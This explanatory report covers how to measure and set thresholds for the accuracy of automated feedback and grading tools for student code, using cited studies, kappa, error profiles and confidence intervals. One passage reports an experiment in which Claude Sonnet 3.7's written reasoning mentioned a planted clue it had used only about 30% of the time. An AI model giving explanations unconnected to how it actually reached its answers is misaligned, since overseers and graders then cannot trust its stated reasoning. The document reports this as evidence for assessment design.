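Accuracy also includes agreement that would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa subtracts. In the example with 1,000 programs, the tool reports the misconception in 14% of them and the teacher finds it in 5%. If each chose programs at random at those rates, both would report 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.7% of the programs and both would pass 0.86 × 0.95 = 81.7%, so they would agree on 82.4%.

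They actually agree on 90%, which is 7.6 points above chance out of a possible 17.6, so kappa is 0.43. For the tool that reports nothing, chance agreement and actual agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues (2026), in *Commenting with Copilot*, provide a real case in which kappa and raw agreement point in different directions. Students in a Java course at the University of Auckland wrote comments that told GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, what code to write. A language model then labelled each comment in three ways:

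- its type, meaning whether it described what the code should do, how, or why
- its expression level, meaning whether it was ordinary language, close to code, or actual code
- the construct it was about, such as a loop or a return statement

To check the labels, one researcher labelled 200 of the comments without seeing the model's answers. The last column of the table follows from the other two by rearranging the kappa formula.

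| Label | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 92.5% | 0.781 | 66% |
| Expression level | 94.0% | 0.771 | 74% |
| Construct | 93.5% | 0.927 | 11% |

Expression level has the highest agreement but the lowest kappa. In the whole study, 90.6% of comments were in ordinary language, so a labeller who gave every comment that label would be right about nine times in ten. No construct covered more than 16.3% of the comments, so a labeller who gave every comment the same construct would be right less than one time in six.

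The model and the researcher disagreed on 12 of the 200 expression levels and on 13 of the constructs. The counts are similar, but probably only 20 to 30 comments in the sample weren't in ordinary language. If most of the 12 disagreements were about those comments, the model was often wrong on the rarer kinds. Kappa reflects this problem, but the 94.0% agreement figure hides it. Both figures measure agreement with one person, who may also have made mistakes.

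Kappa becomes unstable when an error is very rare, because one fewer shared report can lower it by about 0.5. Suppose a tool and a teacher each report the error in two of 100 programs. If they pick the same two, kappa is 1. If they share only one, they still agree on 98% of the programs, but kappa falls to 0.49. If they share none, it is slightly below 0.

In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, two sets of ratings of one quality were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell in one category, so chance agreement was about as high as actual agreement.

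Another option is balanced accuracy, which Imran and Bulathwela use in their companion paper. It averages the tool's success rates on programs with and without the misconception. The tool that reports nothing scores only 50%, because it is right on all the programs without the misconception and none of those with it. But the 90% tool scores 90% whether the misconception affects half the class or one student in a hundred, so balanced accuracy doesn't show how many false alarms a teacher will face.

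Kappa also can't show which categories a tool gets wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked three language models why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring. Kappa between each model and the agreed human labels was between 0.52 and 0.60, about the same as the 0.59 between the two human raters before they discussed their disagreements.

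But the models recognised only 22% of the procedural slips, where the student uses the right method but makes a mistake in carrying it out. They called 61% of them conceptual gaps, so a student who had made an arithmetic slip would have received help with an idea they already understood. The 22% is a rough figure because the excerpts contained only six such slips. Three models judged each slip, and 4 of their 18 verdicts were right.

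### What counts as right

Accuracy also depends on the rule for counting a verdict as right. In *A Multicriteria Evaluation for Data-Driven Programming Feedback Systems*, Shabrina, Marwan and colleagues (2022) replayed the work of the 27 students whose progress panel turned green as they drew a square spiral in the iSnap programming environment. The researchers then compared the software's verdicts with their own.

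The software was 76% accurate, but that figure could be as low as 55% if verdicts that came slightly too early or too late counted as wrong. The lenient count suits a teacher who only wants to know which objectives the class completed in the end. The strict count is more informative for a student watching the panel, because an early green light marks unfinished work as complete.

The researchers also left out every moment when an objective was unfinished and the panel correctly showed nothing, because they couldn't tell whether the software had recognised that the objective was unfinished. Such moments were frequent, and including them would have raised the accuracy and lowered the share of incomplete objectives that the software marked as complete, which was 39%.

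A breakdown by objective is more useful than any of these figures. The table shows the software's first verdict on each objective for each of the 27 students.

| Objective | Right and on time | Too early | Too late | Marked complete when incomplete | Complete but never recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make and use a custom block | 10 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Rotate the correct number of times | 11 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
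| 3. Base the side length on a variable | 16 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Lengthen each side | 7 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| **All** | **44** | **29** | **9** | **14** | **12** |

The 76% accuracy figure does not show which kinds of error occur on which objectives. All 14 of the worst missed errors were on objectives 1 and 2, and all 12 of the lasting false alarms were on objectives 3 and 4. For objective 2, the software checked that the student had put one loop inside another but not how many times the loops ran. Six students submitted programs with the wrong number of repetitions after seeing objective 2 turn green. A teacher who knew this could tell students to check their loop counts themselves and not to worry if objective 4 stayed grey.

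The errors also differed in how often harm accompanied them. The researchers found harm, such as wasted time or a faulty submission, alongside 11 of the 14 objectives that the software wrongly marked complete, but only 3 of the 12 that it never recognised. They judged harm from the logs, and several wrong verdicts often contributed to one harm.

In other studies, the reference label itself is open to question. Tang and colleagues labelled each program with the first error that appeared when the course's software ran it. One exercise asked for the fifth character of a word, and a student wrote `param[5]`, which gives the sixth because Python counts from 0. The program prints the wrong letter for the example word, "CircleCat", but it crashed on a hidden test that used the five-letter word "Happy", so the label became "index error". Four recent language models, which had not seen the hidden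 tests, all called it a logic error, and this was counted as wrong even though it is a reasonable description of the mistake.

Many programs have more than one error. For 97 difficult submissions, experts fixed each error in turn and ran the program again to find the next. The four models named exactly the same set of errors as the experts in only 43% to 48% of cases, although they scored about 80% on a measure that gives credit for a partly right list. The partial-credit score may be enough for a teacher who wants one useful thing to tell the student, but developers of a tool that promises a full list of errors should publish the exact-match rate.

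Wrong labels can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which did not use student code, language models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct. Some of those programs turned out to be faulty, and after the researchers corrected the labels, the rate fell to 3.7%.

A difference of that size matters a great deal when errors are rare. With 90% recall and 5% prevalence, as in the first example, precision is 31% if the false alarm rate is 10.6% and 56% if it is 3.7%. Not all false alarms come from bad labels. Al-Hossami and Bunescu found that language models reported misconceptions in correct student programs that were merely inefficient.

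### An error profile

A tool's developers should publish an error profile instead of a single figure. For each category of error, it should give the recall, the precision and the false alarm rate, with the number of cases behind each. For the tool in the first example, the entry for one misconception would look like this:

| Figure | Value | Cases behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 45 of 50 programs with the misconception |
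| False alarm rate | 10% | 95 of 950 programs without it |
| Precision | 32% | 45 of 140 reports |

The counts determine how far each figure could be from the truth. The test set has 1,000 programs, but the recall is based on only 50 of them. The counts also show how common the misconception is in the test set, so a teacher can recalculate the precision for another class. If 15% of that class held the misconception, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 61%. The profile should also state who or what supplied the reference labels, and how late, partial and uncertain verdicts were counted.

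Developers should report these figures separately for different groups of students, because a tool can work well for most of a class and badly for some of it. Suppose that 10 of the 50 students with the misconception learned another programming language first and write their Python differently. If the tool finds the misconception in all 40 of the others but in only 5 of these 10, its overall recall is still 90%, but its recall for the smaller group is 50%. Something like this happened to Azure, whose correct spiral program never got its last green light because earlier students had used a different block. Students whose habits are rare in the labelled data could often be misjudged in this way.

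Other differences may come from how students write. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) rewrote correct answers with grammar mistakes, informal language or phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and told two language models to ignore style when grading. The models still deducted up to 1.9 points out of 10 from essays, but the differences were close to zero on 20 Python tasks.

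That is reassuring for code, but it covers only 20 tasks and two models. Tools that grade written explanations of code may have more in common with essay graders. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) also suggests that language models reviewing code may treat it differently depending on who seems to have written it.

Checking for such differences requires information about the students, which many datasets lack. Tang and colleagues had no demographic data on individual learners, so they could not compare groups. Even with that information, dividing the programs by group quickly reduces the number in each. In the example above, the smaller group's recall is calculated from 10 programs, so a single different verdict would change it by 10 percentage points.

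## How accurate must a tool be for practice, for teaching and for grades?

Automated feedback on code seems to have no agreed minimum accuracy. Even exam scoring, where testing companies have used software for decades, has no single threshold. Under guidelines from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, each testing programme sets its own threshold and justifies it by the purpose of the test and the harm a wrong score could do. Joanna Williamson describes these guidelines in detail in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a 2026 working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual.

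To set a minimum accuracy for a tool, a teacher can require it to match human graders, borrow criteria from the testing industry, or compare the harm that each kind of error does. These approaches can give different answers for the same tool.

### Matching human graders

How well people agree depends a lot on what they are judging. In *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, Azad, Chen and colleagues studied an Illinois exam question that asked students to explain code in plain English. Two researchers who knew the course judged 1,140 answers independently, with a kappa of 0.83. Since about half the answers were right, they disagreed on roughly one answer in twelve. They settled the disagreements with a third colleague. The automatic grader had a kappa of 0.74 with the settled labels and an accuracy of 89%.

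That grader did worse than the experienced graders, but a similar one at the same university, studied by Li and colleagues, was about as accurate as the course's teaching assistants. A claim that a tool "matches people" therefore means little unless its developers say which people they compared it with.

Misconceptions are harder to judge than one-sentence explanations. In *ProtoTransformer*, Wu, Goodman and colleagues (2021) found that Stanford teaching assistants who graded the same exam programs agreed only 82.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different readings of students' misconceptions and to tiredness.

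Suppose each assistant is right on about 90% of yes-or-no judgments and their mistakes are unrelated. Two assistants will then both be right on 81% of judgments and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A perfect tool would agree with either of them only 90% of the time, because the assistant would be wrong on the rest. On these assumptions, a tool that agrees with a single assistant 82% of the time is as good as another assistant.

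Two assistants who each report a rare misconception in a random 10% of programs would also agree 82% of the time, so a developer who compares a tool with people should publish kappa for both.

Grades for whole programs can be much less consistent. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, in seven groups of four, to grade beginners' Java assignments. Everyone in a group graded the same 40 assignments with the same rubric. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation.

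One assignment appeared twice. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. This is a strict test, since a change in any one grade counts as inconsistent, but it means many graders wouldn't reliably give the same work the same grades.

Markers can agree more closely than this. The researchers who split Rainfall into six rubric items agreed far better once they had discussed their first 30 judgments. Messer and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies, which found that rubrics can make marking more reliable when they are specific to the topic and come with examples or training. So a teacher should check whether two people can agree on a category before asking whether a tool can. If the two people reach an agreement of only 0.2, a tool that matches them is still useless.

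#### Repeated mistakes

Even if a tool is as accurate as a person, its errors may be spread differently among students. Suppose 300 students hand in a Rainfall program, and 30 of them filter out the bad readings first. Ten teaching assistants judge 30 programs each and get 10% wrong, more or less at random. A tool wrongly rejects all 30 programs that filter first and judges the rest correctly. The assistants together make 30 errors, as does the tool, so both are 90% accurate.

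Over ten such exercises, the assistants give a typical student about one wrong verdict. The tool gives ten wrong verdicts to a student who always filters first and none to most of the others. A second assistant would catch most of the first one's errors, but running the tool again would catch none of its errors.

According to Williamson, the ETS guidelines make a similar distinction. Two human markers disagree because of their individual quirks, but a person and a machine may also disagree in systematic ways that disadvantage certain groups of students.

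A teacher who discovers a systematic error can at least correct all 30 programs at once. This isn't always possible with language models, because they may give different answers when they judge the same program twice.

### Criteria from the testing industry

The best-known numerical criteria come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which ETS researchers published in 2012. (This is David Williamson, not the Ofqual paper's author.) Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe how testing programmes commonly apply them:

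- **Agreement with people.** Weighted kappa, or the correlation between human and automated scores, should be at least 0.70. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-point scale a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For right-or-wrong marks, it is the same as ordinary kappa.
- **Loss relative to human agreement.** The kappa between the tool and a person should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two people.
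- **Difference in mean scores.** The tool's average score should differ from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations. This catches a tool that is too generous or too harsh overall.

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the automated score accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. This is a convention, and nobody derived it from what happens to students when a tool falls below it.

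The Illinois grader passes all three. The table uses the published figures, except for the difference in means, which follows from them.

| Criterion | Requirement | Illinois grader |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with human marks | at least 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Loss relative to human agreement | less than 0.10 | 0.83 − 0.74 = 0.09 |
| Difference in mean scores | less than 0.15 | about 0.03 |

The loss is approximate because Azad and colleagues compared the tool with settled labels, not with a single grader. People accepted 51% of answers. The tool accepted 91% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones, or about 52% of all answers. The difference in means is therefore about 1.3 percentage points, or about 0.03 standard deviations, given a standard deviation of 50 points.

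The averages are close because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out. That is good enough for comparing the average scores of two classes, but it doesn't help the students who submitted the 12% of wrong answers that the tool accepted. The criteria are also lenient on rare errors. If a tool and a teacher each report an error in 50 of 1,000 programs and their kappa is 0.70, they agree on only 36 of the 50. The tool's other 14 reports, or 28%, are false alarms.

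The measures can also conflict. Casabianca and colleagues measured how much better an automated score predicts a student's "true" score, the average that many human markers would give, than guessing the overall mean does. A perfect tool would remove all the error left by guessing the mean. On one test item, the tool removed only 25% of it, although its weighted kappa of 0.86 and difference in means of 0.01 would both normally be acceptable.

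The 2012 criteria were meant for software that works alongside human markers in high-stakes tests. Williamson and colleagues noted that a tool marking alone might need stricter ones. The criteria were therefore not designed to justify replacing the graders in a programming course.

#### Beyond agreement

Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels, however accurate the AI is. It bans this because its rules require human judgment and because AI marking carries risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. The ban doesn't cover university homework or practice exercises.

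Williamson argues that agreement with human marks isn't enough even as evidence of quality. Agreement alone supports only the claim that the tool predicts the marks a person would give, perhaps for the wrong reasons. For example, a classifier could learn that programs with tidy variable names are usually correct. It would agree well with teachers on most programs but misjudge a tidy one that didn't work.

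She therefore calls for evidence specific to each qualification, its questions and its candidates, including evidence on whether the marks are equally valid for different groups. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) suggest additional evidence for generative AI, such as whether the scores stay consistent over time and whether the model's stated reasoning fits the definition of what the test should measure.

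In *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 2025), Morley and Walland argue that human examiners can be more trustworthy than language models even if both give the same marks. Examiners can explain a mark to a supervisor, and they work within a system of training, standard-setting and accountability. A language model can also explain a mark, but its explanation may have little to do with how it reached the mark. Morley and Walland cite an experiment in which Anthropic planted clues in questions for its model Claude Sonnet 3.7. On one set of questions, when the model used a clue, its written reasoning mentioned this only about 30% of the time.

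This objection is weaker for judgments that can be checked by running the code. If a tool reports that the Rainfall attempt fails on an empty record, it can supply the list [-999], and anyone can run the program and watch it crash, however the model found the fault. But no test input can confirm that a student believes every line below an `if` belongs to it, or that a program deserves six out of ten for readability.

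Morley and Walland also compare language models with well-run exam boards, but many programming courses rely on teaching assistants with little training. The results of Messer and colleagues suggest that these assistants' marks can be much less dependable than those of exam boards.

### Duties under European law

An annex to the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. One is evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning, so a tool can be high-risk even if it gives no grades. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A tool that sorts programs into groups for a teacher to read might be exempt. Ordinary unit tests probably fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

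For high-risk systems, the main duties that bear on accuracy are:

- **Data.** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also check it for bias.
- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it.
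- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or ignore its output.

The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for marking. It would require a developer to publish an accuracy figure and a school to take account of it, but the school would still have to decide whether the figure was good enough.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the deadline for this group of systems moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stayed the same. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system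 wasn't postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, so it already matters for a chatbot that gives students hints.

A university that builds its own marking tool on a general chatbot should be especially careful. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an organisation that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the heavier duties of a provider.

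Human oversight alone doesn't make an inaccurate tool safe, because people tend to accept a mark that is already in front of them. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten. When that mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the right answer if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. When it was too generous, they corrected it equally well in either case.

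### Weighing the harms

A teacher can also start from the harm that the tool's mistakes do. Let *p* be the probability that a program contains an error, F the harm of a false alarm, and M the harm of a missed error. A correct verdict counts as harmless.

If the tool reports the error, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × F. If it stays silent, the expected harm is *p* × M. Reporting is better when

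(1 − *p*) × F < *p* × M

Adding *p* × F to both sides gives F < *p* × (F + M), and therefore

*p* > F / (F + M)

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, the tool should report an error when its probability exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 25% if a missed error is three times as harmful as a false alarm, and rises to 75% if a false alarm is three times as harmful as a missed error.

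The Illinois experiment on wrong marks gives a rough estimate of both harms, measured by how many percentage points each kind of error lowered students' later success.

| | Harm of a missed error (M) | Harm of a false alarm (F) | Cut-off F / (F + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 40.3 − 28.8 = 11.5 | 67.1 − 61.7 = 5.4 | 0.32 |
| Survey | 37.2 − 16.3 = 20.9 | 67.0 − 36.3 = 30.7 | 0.60 |

The imaginary tool from the previous section (90% recall, 10% false alarm rate) made 45 correct reports and 95 false alarms, so 32% of its reports were right.

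With the interview figures, sending those reports to students would roughly break even. The 45 correct reports would lead to about five more right answers later on (45 × 11.5 percentage points), and the 95 false alarms would lead to about five fewer. With the survey figures, the correct reports would add about nine right answers and the false alarms would remove 29, so it would be better to send nothing. If the misconception affected 20% of the class instead of 5%, 69% of the reports would be right, and the tool would be worth using under either set of figures.

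#### Why the Illinois data don't settle the number

The survey's estimate of F rests on only 19 false alarms. Because that number is so small, the cut-off could lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.7, even if the other figures are unchanged. In the interviews, the measured harm of a false alarm was small enough to be due to chance. If the true harm was zero, the cut-off would also be zero, and the tool should report every error it had any reason to suspect.

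The cut-off also depends on what counts as harm. The survey's cut-off of 0.60 seems to contradict the advice of Li and colleagues to miss fewer errors even if that means more false alarms. They gave that advice because only one in 23 of the answers that went wrong after a false alarm showed a misunderstanding of the code. If a teacher counts only those answers as harm, F in the survey drops from 30.7 to about 1.3 and the cut-off drops to 0.06.

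On the other hand, the figures leave out wasted time, annoyance and lost trust, which would raise F. A teacher can use the rule without these numbers by deciding how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed error, but that decision will be a judgment about the particular course.

#### Trustworthy probabilities

The rule works only if the tool's probabilities are accurate. Of the programs it rates as 30% likely to contain an error, about 30% should contain one. Statisticians call this calibration. A language model can output a confidence of 90% without being right 90% of the time, and Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems don't necessarily reflect their accuracy.

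Even a well-calibrated classifier can give wrong probabilities when the prevalence of an error changes. Developers often train on a set in which half the programs contain the error, to get enough examples of it. If only 5% of programs in a real class contain it, the odds of the error are 19 times lower than in the training set, so a program that the classifier scores at 50% has about a 5% chance of containing it. To reach a true probability of 32%, the interview cut-off, the score would have to be about 90%. A teacher who set the tool's threshold at 32% would get many false alarms.

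If a tool gives no probability, the teacher can compare the cut-off with the tool's precision for each category, as in the example above, provided that the precision was measured in a class with a similar prevalence.

### Thresholds for the three uses

The three approaches matter to different degrees depending on who sees the result.

| Use | Matching people | Testing standards | Weighing harms |
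|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's overview | Not essential if the error rates are known | Difference in means is the most relevant | Low cut-off, since a false alarm costs the teacher a little reading |
| Practice | Relevant if a person would otherwise give feedback | Not written for this use | Compare with no feedback as well as with perfect feedback |
| Grades | Compare with experienced graders and look for repeated mistakes | A minimum, with stricter criteria if the tool marks alone | High cut-off if a false alarm costs marks |

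For a teacher's overview, a mediocre tool can be enough. The imaginary tool reported the misconception in 14% of programs when only 5% had it, which would badly mislead a teacher planning a lecture. But if the teacher knows the recall and the false alarm rate, the true share follows from a simple formula:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. This corrects the estimate for the class but not the tool's individual verdicts. The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes in the false alarm rate. If the real rate were 12% instead of 10%, the formula would give about 2.6%, so a teacher shouldn't use it to compare rare errors that differ only slightly in frequency.

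When students are practising, the alternative to automated feedback is often no feedback. Wu and colleagues sent feedback on 16,000 solutions to a diagnostic exam that the teaching team couldn't have read. Students would otherwise have assessed their own work, and the feedback had no effect on grades. A tool that is worse than a teaching assistant could still help in that situation.

But the tool is worth using only when its share of right comments exceeds H / (B + H), where B is how much a right comment helps a student and H is how much a wrong one harms them, both compared with no comment. Nobody has measured B and H well for programming. The mathematics experiment described earlier suggests that 50% accuracy isn't enough, but it can't show where between 50% and 100% the benefit begins.

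The Stanford students agreed with 97.9% of the comments, and the 1,096 who answered a survey rated the feedback 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness. Their approval is weak evidence that the feedback was correct, because the Illinois students tended to accept wrong marks, especially favourable ones. It also doesn't show that the Stanford students learned more than they would have by assessing themselves.

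The Illinois studies don't settle the comparison with no feedback either, because they compared wrong marks with right ones. In those studies, a missed error always came with a good mark. If a tool gives no message when it finds no error, students may have less reason to stop checking their work. So a practice tool can probably be allowed to miss more errors if it never marks a program correct.

For grades, a false alarm takes marks from a student who earned them, so F is usually larger than it is for practice. Azad and colleagues therefore set different rules for homework and the exam. Students could try homework questions as often as they liked without penalty, so a false alarm only delayed their points. In the exam, where a false alarm could take away marks, the researchers gave students three attempts and accepted that more wrong answers would get through.

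Every student with a right answer that the tool rejected on the first attempt eventually got credit. But among students who never wrote a right answer, the share who got credit rose from 14.9% after one attempt to 32.9% after three. If attempts are independent, a tool that accepts 12% of wrong answers has about a 32% chance of accepting at least one of three. To keep that chance below 5%, it could accept no more than about 1.7% of wrong answers on each attempt. A course that allows retries therefore needs a tool that accepts far fewer wrong answers per attempt, or it must reduce the credit for later attempts.

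## How much can a small labelled set prove?

Checking that a tool is as accurate as a teacher requires means running it on programs that people have already judged, and labelling those programs is slow. Kathi Fisler, who sorted Rainfall solutions by hand for a 2014 study, told Crichton and colleagues that each program took one to two minutes. *Zero Shot Learning for Code Education* gives an average of two minutes for finding misconceptions in Code.org programs. At two minutes each, 50 programs take an hour and 40 minutes and 1,000 take more than 33 hours, so it is tempting to stop at a few dozen.

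### Classifying 178 Rainfall programs

Crichton and colleagues used Fisler's collection of 136 solutions in OCaml and 42 in Pyret, a language designed for teaching. Fisler or one of the researchers labelled each program as Single Loop, Clean First or Clean Multiple. Of the OCaml programs, 44% were Clean First, 36% Single Loop and 20% Clean Multiple, so a classifier that always answered "Clean First" would be right 44% of the time.

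The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new program the label of the most similar labelled program and needs no training. It measures similarity by tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. Each language's compiler produces the trees.

The recurrent neural network reads a program's text as a sequence of words and symbols. It turns each one into a list of 512 numbers and uses these lists, in order, to update a running summary. From the final summary it calculates a probability for each of the three categories. Training adjusts all of these numbers until the network's answers fit the labelled programs.

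The researchers tested both methods by splitting the programs at random into a training set and a test set. They did this 30 times and averaged the results.

| Language | Programs for training | Programs for testing | Nearest neighbour | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 27 | 109 | 85% ± 4 | 79% ± 4 |
| OCaml | 108 | 28 | 91% ± 4 | 89% ± 5 |
| Pyret | 25 | 17 | 67% ± 8 | 79% ± 8 |
| Pyret | 33 | 9 | 71% ± 19 | 87% ± 10 |

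The figures after the ± are presumably standard deviations, which measure how far a typical split's score fell from the average. They are about as large as chance alone would produce in such small tests, since one program in a test of nine changes the score by 11 percentage points.

The nearest-neighbour method probably did badly on Pyret because the Pyret compiler produces much larger trees. Programs in the two languages were about equally long (an average of 116 words and symbols in OCaml and 127 in Pyret), but the trees averaged 50 nodes in OCaml and 196 in Pyret. The extra nodes make incidental differences between programs look large.

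Most of the method's mistakes came from matching programs that were only superficially alike. One Clean Multiple solution had two helper functions, one for the sum and one for the count. Its nearest neighbour was a Clean First solution that also had two helpers, but one cleaned the list and the other added it up. Clean Multiple was also the smallest category, with only five or six examples in a test of 28 programs, so the 91% mostly reflects how the method did on the other two structures.

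### The range behind a percentage

Suppose a classifier gets 26 of 28 test programs right. That is 93%, close to the OCaml average, but its true accuracy may be lower because the result could partly be luck. The **Wilson interval** is a confidence interval for a percentage, calculated by testing possible true accuracies against the observed result.

If the true accuracy were 80%, results from such tests would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 28), or about 7.6 points. The observed 93% is 1.7 standard deviations above 80%. Chance produces a gap of that size fairly often, so 80% remains possible. If the true accuracy were 70%, the gap would be 2.6 standard deviations, which is rare, so we can reject 70%. The 95% interval contains every possible accuracy for which the gap is at most 1.96 standard deviations, and it runs from 77% to 98%.

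For a measured share *p* on *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, the two ends are:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

If a method gets 8 of 9 labelled examples right, about the network's result on Pyret, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 57% to 98%. If it gets 6 right, near the nearest-neighbour result, the interval is 35% to 88%.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, the Wald interval, calculates the standard deviation from the measured share. For 8 of 9 it runs from 68% to 109%, and for a perfect score it has no width, which would wrongly imply that testing nine programs can prove a tool never errs. In an example with 20 cases, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that a Wald interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 85.1% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for Wilson's.

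A method that is easier to do by hand is to add two right answers and two wrong ones to the results, then apply the textbook formula for a confidence interval. For 26 right answers out of 28, this gives 76% to 99%. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) recommends this kind of adjustment, especially for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1.

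The table shows what a measured accuracy of 90% is worth at three sizes, with the labelling time at two minutes a program.

| Test programs | Right | True accuracy, 95% interval | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 1 h 40 min |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 6 h 40 min |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 33 h 20 min |

Fifty labelled programs are enough to reject a tool that is right 60% of the time, but not to reliably distinguish a tool that is right 82% of the time from one that is right 94% of the time. Halving the width of the confidence interval around a tool's measured accuracy takes about four times as many labels.

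When the number of labels is fixed, using more of them for training leaves fewer for testing, so the estimate of accuracy is less precise. The nearest-neighbour classifier with 27 OCaml examples got about 93 of 109 test programs right, which gives an interval of 77% to 91% for its accuracy. With 108 examples it got about 26 of 28 right, which gives 77% to 98%. The second classifier is probably better, but a single split does not show that either one is right more than about 77% of the time.

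### Repeated splits of one class

Thirty splits of the OCaml programs, with 28 test programs each, produce 840 verdicts, but they cover only 136 programs, each tested about six times. If the classifier gets an unusual program wrong once, it will probably get it wrong most of the other times too. The 136 programs therefore support an accuracy interval of about 85% to 95% at best, wider than the 89% to 93% that 840 separate programs would give.

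The ± 4 shows only how much the result depends on which of these programs are in the test part. It can't show how the result would change if 136 other students had taken the course, because those students are in none of the splits. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make the same point about medical data in *Model validation in machine learning*. Repeating the split makes the figure more stable, but it adds no new patients.

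*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) describes a rough correction that goes back to a 2003 paper by Nadeau and Bengio. If the results of *K* splits have standard deviation *s*, the uncertainty of their average is

*s* × √( 1/*K* + test programs / training programs )

The first term shrinks as the number of splits grows, but the second stays the same, so adding splits can narrow the interval only so far. For the OCaml result, the standard error is 4 × √(1/30 + 28/108), or about 2.2 points, which gives an interval of roughly 87% to 95%. Without the second term, the interval would be 90% to 92%. For Pyret, the corrected interval is 76% to 98% for the network and about 50% to 92% for the nearest-neighbour method. The network may well be better on Pyret, but 42 programs are too few to be sure.

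Brain-imaging researchers have had the same problem with samples of about this size. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated a classifier whose true accuracy was 75% and estimated that accuracy by repeatedly splitting 100 cases. About one estimate in ten was wrong by 10 points or more. In a public contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, the organisers scored every entry on two test sets, of 30 and 28 people. An entry's two scores often differed widely, with error bounds of about 15 points either way.

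Intervals calculated from the spread between cross-validation splits tend to be too narrow. In one example in *Cross-validation* (2021), they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

All of these intervals hold only if the next students resemble the ones in the labelled set. A different teacher, assignment or language can change the accuracy by more than any of the intervals allows.

### A second case: 207 Snap programs

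Shi, Shah and colleagues (2021) used a somewhat larger set and a harder task in *Toward Semi-Automatic Misconception Discovery Using Code Embeddings*. Over four semesters, they collected 207 programs from a university course for students who weren't majoring in computing. The students drew a square spiral in Snap, a language in which programs are built from blocks. Teachers graded each program on six pass-or-fail rubric items, such as putting the drawing commands inside a loop and lengthening each side. Only 38% of the students passed all six.

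The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a program had passed everything. They trained on 80% of the programs, tested on the remaining 41 or so, and repeated this 50 times. Their main model was code2vec, a neural network that represents a program by paths between points in its syntax tree.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not fully right" | 64.0% |
| Support vector machine, working from word counts | 69.7% |
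| Ordinary neural network, working from word counts | 71.7% |
| code2vec | 75.7% |

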